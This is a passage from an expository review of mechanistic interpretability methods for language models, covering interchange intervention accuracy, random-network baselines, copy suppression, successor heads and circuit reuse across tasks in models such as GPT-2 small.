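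This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. It also shows that a perfect IIA alone needn't be evidence of anything the network learned. But even flexible alignments didn't always succeed in practice. The IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing. For one of their hierarchical equality algorithms, which copies the first shape unchanged, the IIA stayed at about 50% under every alignment they tried. They think a larger alignment would have succeeded.

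Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found too many explanations even without such flexible alignments. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking whether each input is the only 1 and combining the results. The network was small enough to search exhaustively. They tested just two algorithms and found 159 alignments with perfect IIA, including some for each.

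They also tried the opposite order, first finding parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then interpreting the neurons as logic gates. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy, which had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment.

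These counts overstate the disagreement because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, even though a network can easily hold a value in one neuron and copy it to another. The more troubling result is that different algorithms also passed. XOR has only four distinct inputs, which make only 16 pairs of base and source, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. Training the same network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from these networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why.

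### Making the test harder to pass

The simplest reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear alignments, such as the rotations in DAS. Their theorem doesn't apply to these, and the experiments give some reason to prefer them. In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of linear alignments rose with the model's performance on the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. The most flexible alignment had nearly perfect IIA from the start of training, when the model couldn't do the task.

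This restriction assumes that the network represents its variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the assumption for language models because nobody had yet found a pretrained one that represents a causal variable non-linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations, and Sutter and colleagues think there is already strong evidence of non-linear encoding in neural networks more generally. Part of the dispute is about what counts as linear, since both papers cite work on features that need several dimensions, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* classes these as linear. The lack of counterexamples is also limited evidence for linearity, because a method that searches only for linear representations can't find any other kind.

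Linear alignments don't remove every problem either. Their IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, so Sutter and colleagues suggest that even a rotation may learn part of the task. A linear patch can also work through a dormant pathway. Sutter and colleagues recommend a linear alignment when there is independent reason to expect a linear representation. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh accuracy against the complexity of the alignment, with no agreed way to do so.

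Testing on new inputs helps if the inputs differ in a way that matters to the claim. In the IOI experiment, testing on new names exposed the flexible alignment, while testing on new sentences with familiar names did not. A role such as "records whether the giver was named first" shouldn't depend on which names appear, so an alignment that fails on new names hasn't isolated that role. In the addition example, the equivalent would be to train on small numbers and test on larger ones.

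Researchers can also run the whole procedure on networks with random weights. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, take their title from a 2009 experiment in which scientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because the scientists had tested so many small regions without correcting for chance. The paper collects reports of interpretability methods that find similarly convincing explanations in random networks, and proposes a statistical test:

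$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one}}{1 + \text{number of random networks}}.$$

Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 20 randomly initialised copies of the model. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The test is coarse because the smallest possible $p$ with 20 random networks is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer must beat all 20 to reach the usual 5% threshold.

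Those experiments don't include interchange interventions, but the same comparison applies. If a flexible alignment reaches 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in every random model, a score of 100% in the trained model has a $p$-value of 1. For a fair comparison, the researcher has to train a new alignment for each random model, with the same flexibility and amount of data as the trained model's alignment.

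Méloux and colleagues call beating random networks "a very low bar". It shows that training affected the score, but two rival algorithms may both pass this test. A swap like the one with [8, 7, 6] can then distinguish them.

### What a passed test supports

An IIA of 98% is an average over particular inputs and particular swaps. Asiaee (2026) argues in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a claim based on this score should specify both. For example, a researcher who swaps each variable with a probability of 10% is mostly testing mild changes to the network's state. At 50%, the changes are much more severe, so the score measures something different.

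The choice of inputs can also hide a systematic error. If 95% of the test pairs have partial sums below 10, a component that holds only the last digit scores at least 95%. A researcher might report this as strong evidence that the component holds the whole sum and dismiss the few failures as random. Examining the failures, or scoring larger sums separately, would show that it does not hold the whole sum.

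Sampling error is easier to handle. By a standard bound that Asiaee uses, estimating IIA to within two percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 4,600 randomly chosen swaps. This guarantee assumes the researcher fixed the number of swaps in advance. A researcher who checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good needs wider confidence intervals, which Asiaee also provides. Deliberately searching for failures is also useful, but the researcher needs to reweight the results before including them in the average.

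Suppose the component in the addition network passes the test on new numbers with a linear alignment, and the result is much better than the same procedure gives on random networks. The researcher can then say that, for numbers in the tested range, patching this component changes the output as changing $x_1 + x_2$ would. This supports a claim about what information the component carries and how later components use it. As with head A and the name, it doesn't show that the component produced that information itself.

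*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that the result does not rule out other mechanisms either. The addition network could use this component for small numbers and a different one for large numbers, and swaps tested only on small numbers could still give a perfect score. The claim should therefore specify the component, the range of numbers, the alignment and the kinds of swap.

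## What it means for a component to keep the same function

An attention head uses the same weights on every prompt, so if its function is just the rule that turns its inputs into outputs, that function can't change unless someone trains the model further. Researchers often find that a head does different things on different kinds of prompts, which can happen under a fixed rule because the result depends on the inputs.

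Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, write the rule with two matrices. $W_{QK}$ determines where the head attends, and $W_{VO}$ determines what it writes. If $X$ is the residual stream, with one row for each position, the head's output is

$$Y = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_{QK} X^\top}{\sqrt{d/H}}\right) X\, W_{VO},$$

where $d$ is the width of the stream and $H$ is the number of heads in each layer. The matrices stay fixed, but $X$ depends on the prompt and on what earlier layers have added. Three things can therefore differ between prompts:

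- what the head responds to, because the attention weights depend on $X$
- what the head writes, because this depends on the positions it attends to
- how later components use the output, which the formula doesn't cover at all

A component's effect on the answer can change even when the component does the same thing, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a head writes the number it finds in a question, and a later component adds this number in "3 more than 10" but subtracts it in "3 fewer than 10". The head does the same thing in both cases, but if a researcher patches in a 4 instead of the 3, the answer rises by 1 in the first case and falls by 1 in the second.

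A head's importance can also vary while all three stay the same, for example when another head can supply the same name. So neither a change in a head's measured effect nor a constant effect shows whether its role has changed.

### A description, a range of contexts and a tolerance

In The Brains Blog's *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, the philosopher James Woodward calls a causal relation stable, or invariant, to the extent that it would still hold if other things changed. Shooting someone through the heart at close range would kill them whatever the weather or their income. Dropping a sheet of paper from a tall building causes it to land in a certain spot, but it would have landed elsewhere if the wind had been slightly different. Both relations are causal, but the first is more stable. Woodward argues that more stable relations are more worth knowing because they are more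 "exportable" to new situations.

A relation can also be stable within limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of Hooke's law, $F = -kX$, which correctly predicts the force of a spring until someone stretches it too far. The law is still useful if people know roughly where it stops working.

A claim about a component's role can include its limits in the same way. Let $D$ be a description of the role, $C$ a range of contexts and $I$ a set of interventions. Let $E(c,i)$ be the change in output that a researcher measures after intervention $i$ in context $c$, and let $\hat{E}_D(c,i)$ be the change that the description predicts. The component is a *stable unit of computation* under $D$, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

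$$\left|E(c,i) - \hat{E}_D(c,i)\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } c \in C \text{ and } i \in I.$$

An average over the contexts, such as interchange intervention accuracy, supports only a weaker claim.

Under this definition, a component can keep the same function even when its effect changes. In the example with numbers, the description "writes a number that gets added to the answer" holds only for questions with "more than". The description "writes a number that gets added after 'more' and subtracted after 'fewer'" correctly predicts both results, so the head is a stable unit across both kinds of question.

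The IOI circuit shows how a reasonable description of a component can fail when the range of prompts widens slightly. Wang and colleagues found that the induction heads signal where the repeated name first appeared, but didn't work out how the signal represents this. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested what the signal depends on by patching the outputs of the two layers that contain these heads and measuring how much of the logit difference remained, compared with setting these outputs to zero. 93% remained when the patches came from prompts with different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two copies of the name, but 43% remained when the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside".

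If the signal recorded the name's position in the sentence, the extra text should have done more damage than changing one word. Kissane and colleagues conclude that the signal records whether the repeated name came before or after "and". The two descriptions make the same predictions on the original templates because those templates all join the names with "and".

A description's level of detail matters as much as the range of contexts it covers. The formula for $Y$ describes a head exactly in every context, but the only way to get a prediction from it is to run the model. "Moves information between positions" is short and always true, but it applies to every attention head. A task label such as "negative name mover" is more informative about IOI sentences, but gives no prediction for a text without names.

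Philosophers disagree about how to choose between such levels. One common view prefers the explanation that answers more questions about what would happen if things were different. Critics object that this always favours the lowest level, since more detail answers more questions. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, also warns of the opposite error, where a criterion recommends explanations so high-level that they are almost vacuous. A useful description of a head has to be short enough for a person to make a prediction with it, and specific enough that the prediction could be wrong.

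### One operation behind two task labels

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers in IOI, also had a second task label. Researchers who studied repeated sequences had found "anti-induction" heads, which lower the logit of the token that followed an earlier copy of the current sequence, and 10.7 does this too. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, replaced both labels with one operation:

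1. Earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the prompt.
2. The head attends back to that word.
3. The head lowers the word's logit.

In "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers wrongly predict "love" because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the right answer, "war", more likely. The head performs the same operation in an IOI sentence. The name movers predict "Mary", and the head attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, even though "Mary" is the right answer.

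McDougall and colleagues first tested this description against the weights. For every word in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that word. For 84.7% of the words, the word's own logit was among the ten that fell most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the stream contained only a prediction of one word. In 95.7% of cases, that same word got the highest attention score.

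They then measured how much of the head's effect the description covers on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. They removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and compared the result with mean-ablating its direct effect on the logits:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{CS}}}{D_{\text{MA}}}.$$

$D_{\text{MA}}$ is the average distance between the model's original predictions and its predictions after mean ablation, and $D_{\text{CS}}$ is the corresponding average distance when copy suppression remains. Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect. In the 1% of cases where the head mattered most, it explained 88.1%.

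The description also explains why 10.7 does less harm in IOI after S-inhibition head 8.6 is ablated. The name movers then predict "Mary" less strongly, so 10.7 has less to suppress. For the same reason, 10.7 contributes to self-repair. After McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the repair by later components.

Head 10.7 is a fairly stable unit over ordinary web text by the definition above, but the 76.9% overstates how much the description predicts. The test kept the head's own attention weights for the words the head was allowed to suppress, so it measured which words the head suppresses but not how strongly. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain exactly when copy suppression occurs or how strong it is. The remaining 23.1% could also be concentrated in a rare kind of text where the head does something else.

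The result doesn't automatically apply to every head with one of the old labels. Across several model families, heads that scored high on one of the two tasks usually scored high on the other, but McDougall and colleagues also found some heads that did only one. Copy suppression was weaker in the larger Llama-2 models.

### Successor heads and their other behaviours

*Successor heads* look like another case where one operation covers many tasks. Gould, Ong and colleagues (*Successor Heads*, 2023) found heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "first" into "second" and "1" into "2". They counted a head as a successor head if its weights favoured the next item for more than half of the tokens in eight such sequences. These heads appear in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

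Gould and colleagues then looked at what the clearest successor head in Pythia-1.4B does on ordinary text. They took 128 random passages from The Pile, a large text collection, and found the places where removing the head's direct effect made the model's prediction worse. They sorted these cases into four behaviours by comparing the correct next token with the tokens the head attended to most.

| Behaviour | The right next token is | Example |
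|---|---|---|
| Succession | the next item after an attended token | "14- and" → "15" |
| Greater-than | a later item in the same sequence, but not the next one | "first" → "third" |
| Acronym | an acronym whose last letter begins the most attended word | "Defense" → "OSD" |
| Copying | an attended token that has already appeared | a repeated word |

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's total benefit to the model. Greater-than, acronyms and copying together accounted for 33.1%, and the remaining 28.7% fit none of these categories. These shares are only a rough guide to the head's operations because they depend on which tokens the head attended to and which token came next. For instance, a case can fit the definition of copying even if the head helped in some other way.

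The description "raises later items in the sequence, especially the next one" can cover the first two behaviours. The head's weights give more support to later items than to earlier ones, so this description predicts both "second" and "third" after "first". Gould and colleagues don't fully know how the head produces this preference. They found that it uses directions in its input that represent a number's last digit to find the next number. Those directions alone don't produce the preference for larger numbers.

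Acronyms don't fit this description. A researcher who had only seen how the head handles days, months and numbers would not expect it to turn "Defense" into "OSD". A broader description, "writes something related to the word it attends to", would cover all four behaviours, but it can't be used to predict which related word the head will write.

Another option is to join the descriptions and say that the successor head raises later items in sequences and also completes acronyms. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, joining Galileo's law of falling bodies to Boyle's law of gases gives a statement that applies to more systems than either law, but someone who wants to know what the pressure of a gas depends on learns nothing from the half about falling bodies. Similarly, the joint description of the head covers more text than "succession" does, but knowing that the head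 completes acronyms doesn't help anyone predict what it does with months. Copy suppression is different because the same three steps explain what happens in both tasks.

A joint description also needs a rule for which behaviour to expect. Gould and colleagues point out that the two behaviours can compete, since "the First Limited Corporation" could lead to either "Second" or "FLC". Without a rule, the description lists possible results but doesn't predict which one will occur.

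### How many heads have several behaviours

Kissane and colleagues tried to estimate how many of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small do more than one task. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many directions, each active on only a few inputs. For each head, they examined by hand the ten directions it contributes to most. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks. The estimate depends on human judgement of which directions are related, and a single operation like copy suppression could look like several tasks to someone who hadn't thought of it.

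They checked one case without the autoencoders. Head 10.2 seemed both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and to complete web addresses after "pic.twitter.com/". They built a set of prompts for each task and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 10.2 had the largest effect on both tasks. This head is also one of the backup name movers in IOI. Copying could explain the digits and the names, but it doesn't obviously explain how the head helps to predict the random-looking characters in a new web address.

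Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, took a broader but shallower approach, measuring where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend while the model processes novels. Oskin excluded attention to "sinks", tokens that heads attend to when they have little to contribute, and sorted the rest into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one. The median head's most common operation accounted for only 23% of its remaining attention, and only one head came close to performing just one operation.

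The result changes with coarser categories. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads were almost purely local, meaning they attended to nearby tokens. The categories also depend mostly on the attended token's position, which may not match the head's operation. For example, a copy suppression head could perform the same operation whether it attends to a word 5 or 500 tokens back.

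Ablation results are harder to interpret when a head has several functions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablating such a head disrupts all its functions, so the result shows that the head matters but not which function is responsible. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises giving heads separate names, partly because a head can have several functions and partly because a list of names hides how heads are related.

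### Absolutism and contextualism about brain areas

Neuroscientists have long faced the same problem with brain areas. In an essay for iCog, the philosopher Daniel Burnston calls the traditional position *absolutism*. It holds that researchers have localised a function only if they can match one area with one function. Burnston defends *contextualism*, the view that an area's function can depend on what else is happening in the brain or the environment.

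Burnston's main example is area MT, a part of the visual system that textbooks describe as representing motion. More than 93% of its cells also represent how far away an object is, and many do so even when nothing is moving. Other responses in MT represent the tilt and slant of surfaces. Splitting the area into a motion part and a depth part wouldn't give each part a single function, because many of the same cells represent both.

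A contextualist therefore describes MT with an open-ended list that pairs each function with the contexts where MT performs it. Burnston argues that we can still use such lists to tell areas apart. Another visual area, V4, also represents some kinds of motion and depth, but in different contexts. For example, V4 can represent bumps that stick out towards the viewer, which MT can't.

The main objection is that an open list doesn't generalise. If MT may do something new in the next experiment, researchers can't predict what it will do from the list of its past functions. Burnston replies that "MT represents motion" is still a strong generalisation, since it holds for moving dots, moving bars and many other stimuli, even though it isn't universal. The list also helps in a new context, where researchers can start by assuming that MT performs one of its known functions, then find out whether it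 does that, does nothing, or does something new that they must add to the list.

This reply shows that contextual descriptions can guide research, but accepting it means giving up some predictive power. A starting hypothesis suggests which experiment to run, but it isn't enough for someone who wants to rely on the result without running the experiment. As the list grows, learning that the next case probably matches something on it becomes less informative.

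Absolutists could also give each brain area a single *computation* that it applies to different kinds of information. Burnston (2016), in *Computational neuroscience and localized neural function*, argues that this doesn't work for MT. Researchers have several good models of what MT does, but each covers only some of its responses. Models general enough to cover all of them also apply to almost any other brain area, so they don't distinguish MT from other areas or predict what it will do in a given context.

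As a description of an attention head, "moves information between positions" has the same weakness. But copy suppression shows that a description between these extremes sometimes exists. It applies to texts with and without names, it is false of most heads, and researchers can use it to predict which word the head will suppress. Absolutism is therefore nearly right about head 10.7, while contextualism seems to fit the successor head in Pythia-1.4B better. General facts about attention heads don't settle which view is right for a particular head.

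Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, takes a middle position by distinguishing what a part can do, its *competence*, from what it does on a given occasion, its *performance*. A car's piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air when the car accelerates, and can compress air alone to slow the car down. It keeps each ability while doing the other. On this view, MT can have a fixed set of functions even though the context determines which of them it performs.

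A head's weights fix what it would write for any input, so its competence stays the same from prompt to prompt while its performance varies. Burnston objects that researchers want to know what a brain area contributes to behaviour, which depends on the context. Barack answers that explanations in neuroscience also have to generalise across occasions, including those when the part fails to perform its function. Both points matter for language models. The successor head keeps its ability to complete acronyms even while it is counting, but to predict its effect on a new prompt, a researcher also has to know which ability the head will use and what later components will do with the result.

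### From the tasks studied to a new task

Suppose researchers have tested a head on three tasks and found that it copies a word each time. If the head has one role everywhere, they can expect it to copy on a fourth task too. If its role depends on context, the three results support this prediction only to the extent that the fourth task resembles the others in whatever determines the role. Extending a causal claim to a new setting therefore needs its own argument. More tests of the same kind won't help much. For example, testing more IOI sentences with "and" would not have revealed that the position signal depends on that word.

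Researchers usually study a head on tasks where it has a large effect, so these tasks aren't a random sample of what it does. Tests on ordinary text reduce this bias. The OpenWebText results for head 10.7 support predictions about how the head behaves on other web pages, but they are weaker evidence about its behavior on tasks that rarely appear there.

Evidence from the weights doesn't depend on a set of prompts. Elhelo and Geva calculated which tokens a head would promote if it attended to a given word, and checked these against lists of pairs, such as countries and their capitals. If the head would promote the right capital for enough countries, they counted it as a country-to-capital head. Removing the heads with the highest scores for this relation reduced accuracy on questions about capitals from 97% to 0%, while removing random heads reduced it only to 95%. Accuracy on other tasks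 stayed at about 90%.

In Llama-3.1 8B, the scores from the weights mostly agreed well with what the heads wrote on actual prompts. For capitals, the correlation was 0.85 whether the researchers made the head attend only to the country's name or let it attend to the whole prompt. For the relation between a word and its last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 without the attention restriction. Elhelo and Geva take the drop as a sign that some heads perform different operations in different contexts. Their method examines only $W_{VO}$, so it can show what a head would write about a word but not whether the head will attend to it.

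A description of a component is more useful for prediction if it includes when the behavior should occur. Copy suppression should occur when earlier layers predict a word that is already in the prompt. A researcher can check for this condition on a new task before changing anything in head 10.7. If it holds, the researcher can change the earlier prediction from one word in the prompt to another. The head should then attend to the second word and lower its logit. If the head keeps lowering the first word's logit instead, copy suppression is the wrong description of what it does on that task, even if the head has a large effect on the answer.

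## Whether components keep their roles across prompts and tasks

When researchers say that a model "reuses" a component on a new prompt or task, they may mean any of three things:

- A search for important components selects it in both cases.
- Removing it does similar damage in both cases.
- It does the same thing in both cases, so one description of its role predicts the results of interventions in either.

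A component is a stable unit of computation only if it does the same thing across prompts and tasks, but most of the published evidence is about whether a search selects the component and how much damage removing it does. A search can select the same head for two tasks even though removing it ruins one and only slightly harms the other. Removing a head can do equal damage to two tasks even though the head copies a name in one and detects a repeated word in the other. As the previous section explained, a head can also keep its role while its importance changes.

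### Different circuits for one task

Even within one task, a component's measured effect varies a lot between prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, noised the connections between GPT-2 small's components one at a time and recorded the exact effect on each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean.

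Measuring each effect exactly takes a separate run for every connection, so large studies usually rely on *attribution* methods, which estimate all the effects at once. The simplest multiplies the difference between a component's clean and corrupted activations by the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the activation changes. The standard deviation of these estimates often exceeded their mean.

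A circuit search averages such scores over many prompts and keeps the connections that pass a cut-off, so a small change in an average can add or remove a connection. To see how much this matters, Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts at random 100 times, repeated the search each time, and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{\text{connections in both circuits}}{\text{connections in either circuit}}.$$

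The average overlap across three models and three tasks was 0.561. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher average, 0.799, but that figure leaves out one of the three tasks, so the two aren't directly comparable. The overlap also depended on the search settings. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search on the same model for the greater-than task, in which the model completes a span of years with a later year. For six of them, the overlap with the median circuit was between 0.086 and 0.571.

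More prompts or better estimates might remove some of this instability. Several circuits may also explain the behaviour equally well, in which case no amount of data would single one out. Méloux and colleagues note that their results are consistent with the second explanation but don't prove it.

Two different circuits that explain the same behaviour may describe the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model sees a sequence of unrelated words such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and should predict D. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixture. For each of these conditions, they ran three circuit searches in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

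Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-410M, for example, the average Jaccard index was 0.446 within a band and 0.430 between bands. The difference is statistically reliable, and a researcher who only compared the circuits might conclude that the model has special connections for rare words.

To check what the extra connections do, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appear in all five conditions, added those found in only one, and tested the result on every band. The average gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the added connections' own band, depending on the model, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly on their own band. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy. The paper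 calls this *phantom specialization*.

A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, depending on a cue. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In the six models where ablation had confirmed that the rules relied on different components, the same tests detected differences in both structure and function. However, the tests compare connections between whole components, so they could miss a head that uses one part of its activation for rare words and another part for common ones.

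### The same circuit with different inputs

An unchanged circuit does not necessarily mean an unchanged computation. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 small on IOI sentences that repeat both names, such as "Mary and John went to the shop. Mary was happy. John gave a drink to". The algorithm that Wang and colleagues described removes the repeated name and outputs the other, so it should fail here. A second variant mentions Mary three times and John twice.

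| Sentences | Logit difference, whole model | Logit difference, original circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The model still prefers the right name on both variants, though less strongly. The original circuit does better than the whole model when everything outside it is mean-ablated, which Nainani and colleagues traced to the ablation itself. On ordinary sentences, only the second "John" has an important route through the duplicate token heads, so the original circuit includes that route and leaves out the equivalent routes for other words. With those other routes ablated, the circuit can only detect that "John" is repeated, and it always suppresses "John". In the whole model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary".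 The circuit's high score therefore comes from the test method and isn't evidence of how the model handles these sentences.

Nainani and colleagues then searched for a circuit for each variant. Both new circuits have the same 26 heads as the original and all 110 of its connections. The first variant adds 10 connections and the second adds 20, which gives overlaps of 92% and 85%. They built the new circuits by adding to the old one, which makes a high overlap more likely. But when they repeated path patching on the new sentences, they again found the same name movers and S-inhibition heads.

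In these sentences, the duplicate token heads still seem to signal that a name is a repeat. They now also send this signal for "Mary", which makes the later heads suppress the right answer. The same operation can therefore help or harm, depending on which name it applies to. But "remove the repeated name" fails as a description of the whole algorithm, because it doesn't predict which of two repeated names the model will suppress.

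Head 2.2 may be part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues classed it as a previous token head, which copies information about a name to the next word. In the new sentences, it attends much more strongly to whichever name comes first, and the model does better when that name is the right answer. A researcher would not expect this preference from the label "previous token head".

Ordinary IOI sentences also vary more than they seem to. In "Justin and Daniel ... Daniel gave", the right answer is the first name in the pair, and in "Jack and Kelly ... Jack gave" it is the second. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that GPT-2 small uses partly different circuits for the two orders. Their method traces a circuit for a single prompt without patching activations from another one:

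1. Choose a head and a word that it attends to.
2. Split the head's input into the contributions of earlier components, along directions given by the head's own query and key matrices.
3. Remove the most influential contributions until the attention weight falls below a threshold.
4. Treat the removed contributions as the signals that caused the attention, and repeat the process for the heads that sent them.

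GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clear groups that matched the order of the names, regardless of how the sentence was worded. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped mainly by wording. So a researcher testing a circuit on varied prompts can't assume that the variation that matters in one model also matters in another.

Name mover 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2 small's groups. In both, it attends to the correct name and copies it, but the signals that direct its attention are very different. When the correct name comes second, four heads mark it with a feature automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching feature at the end of the prompt. When the correct name comes first, 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. This fits Kissane and colleagues' earlier result that the circuit records whether the repeated name came before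 or after "and".

A language model wrote these labels, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a label that passed a statistical test, so the exact descriptions are tentative. The grouping of circuits is firmer because it doesn't use the labels. Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages. When the multilingual model mGPT processes IOI sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, it uses many of the same components, but some of the signals between them depend on the language.

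Head 9.9 performs the same operation and has the same effect on later components for both name orders, but it takes in different information. The description "copies the name that earlier heads direct it to" therefore fits both orders, while "copies the second name in the pair" fits only one. Comparing only lists of heads would show that the model reuses 9.9, but not that the head's input differs.

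### The same heads on a second task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, ran a stronger test by using what they knew about heads from IOI to predict the result of an intervention on another task, Colored Objects. The prompt in this task gives a worked example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 small does this poorly, so they used GPT-2 Medium, after first checking that it had an IOI circuit similar to the one in GPT-2 small.

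Path patching identified the most important heads for each task. Of the 32 heads in at least one of the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. The circuits also have similar steps. Duplicate token and induction heads detect a repeated word, which is a name in IOI and an object such as "pencil" in the colour task. Other heads then use this information to direct the mover heads, which copy a word to the output.

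The main difference is that inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name in IOI, whereas "content gatherer" heads steer them towards the right colour in the colour task, using information about the object in the question. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to guessing among three colours. When they did the same to randomly chosen heads, accuracy was 49.9%.

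The inhibition heads are also active in the colour task, but they don't help. They spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the worked example. When the model was wrong, it always named one of the other two listed colours. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if an inhibition head steers the mover heads away from whatever it attends to, making the inhibition heads attend only to the two wrong colours should help the model choose the right one. They also did this to the negative mover head, which lowers the logit of the word it attends to.

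| Heads made to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The combined intervention caused no new mistakes and changed the mover heads as predicted. On the examples the model had originally got right, the heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

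The intervention's result is better evidence of a shared role than the 78% overlap, because a search could select the same heads for two tasks even if they did different things in each. The intervention relied on a claim about what the inhibition heads do in IOI, and that claim could have been wrong for colours. For example, if the mover heads had responded only to inhibition signals about names, their attention to the wrong colours would not have fallen.

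The rise in accuracy is less convincing on its own, because Merullo and colleagues had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend. Pointing the negative mover head at the wrong colours is almost certain to improve accuracy, since the head makes the model less likely to output whatever it attends to. The change in the mover heads' attention is more informative because they didn't set it directly.

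The experiment also shows that the inhibition heads can do something in the colour task that they don't ordinarily do there. In Barack's terms, their competence carries over from IOI but their performance doesn't. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the information about which object the question asks for may not be available yet when the inhibition heads run, but they didn't test this.

The same paper also reports a circuit for the greater-than task, to show that high overlap isn't automatic. Only 3 of its 18 components (17%) are in the IOI circuit, and only 4 (22%) are in the colour circuit. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because nine of the 18 components are MLP blocks, which the searches for the other two circuits didn't include. Counting only attention heads, the overlaps are 3 of 9 and 4 of 9. These are still well below the 78% overlap between the IOI and colour circuits, but they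 don't show how much the tasks overlap in the MLP blocks they use.

### Components that every task needs

Two tasks may share components because they use the same algorithm, or because the model needs those components for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tried to distinguish the two by ablating each task's circuit and measuring the damage to other tasks. They tested five models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters each on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions.

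For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consists of the components selected in at least half of the examples. *Reuse* is the average share of an example's own selection that belongs to the task's circuit. If $C_i$ is the selection for example $i$ and $S$ is the task's circuit, then

$$\text{reuse} = \text{average over } i \text{ of } \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

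The *specificity gap* compares the damage from a task's own circuit with the damage from the others. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. With six tasks,

$$\text{specificity gap for } A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

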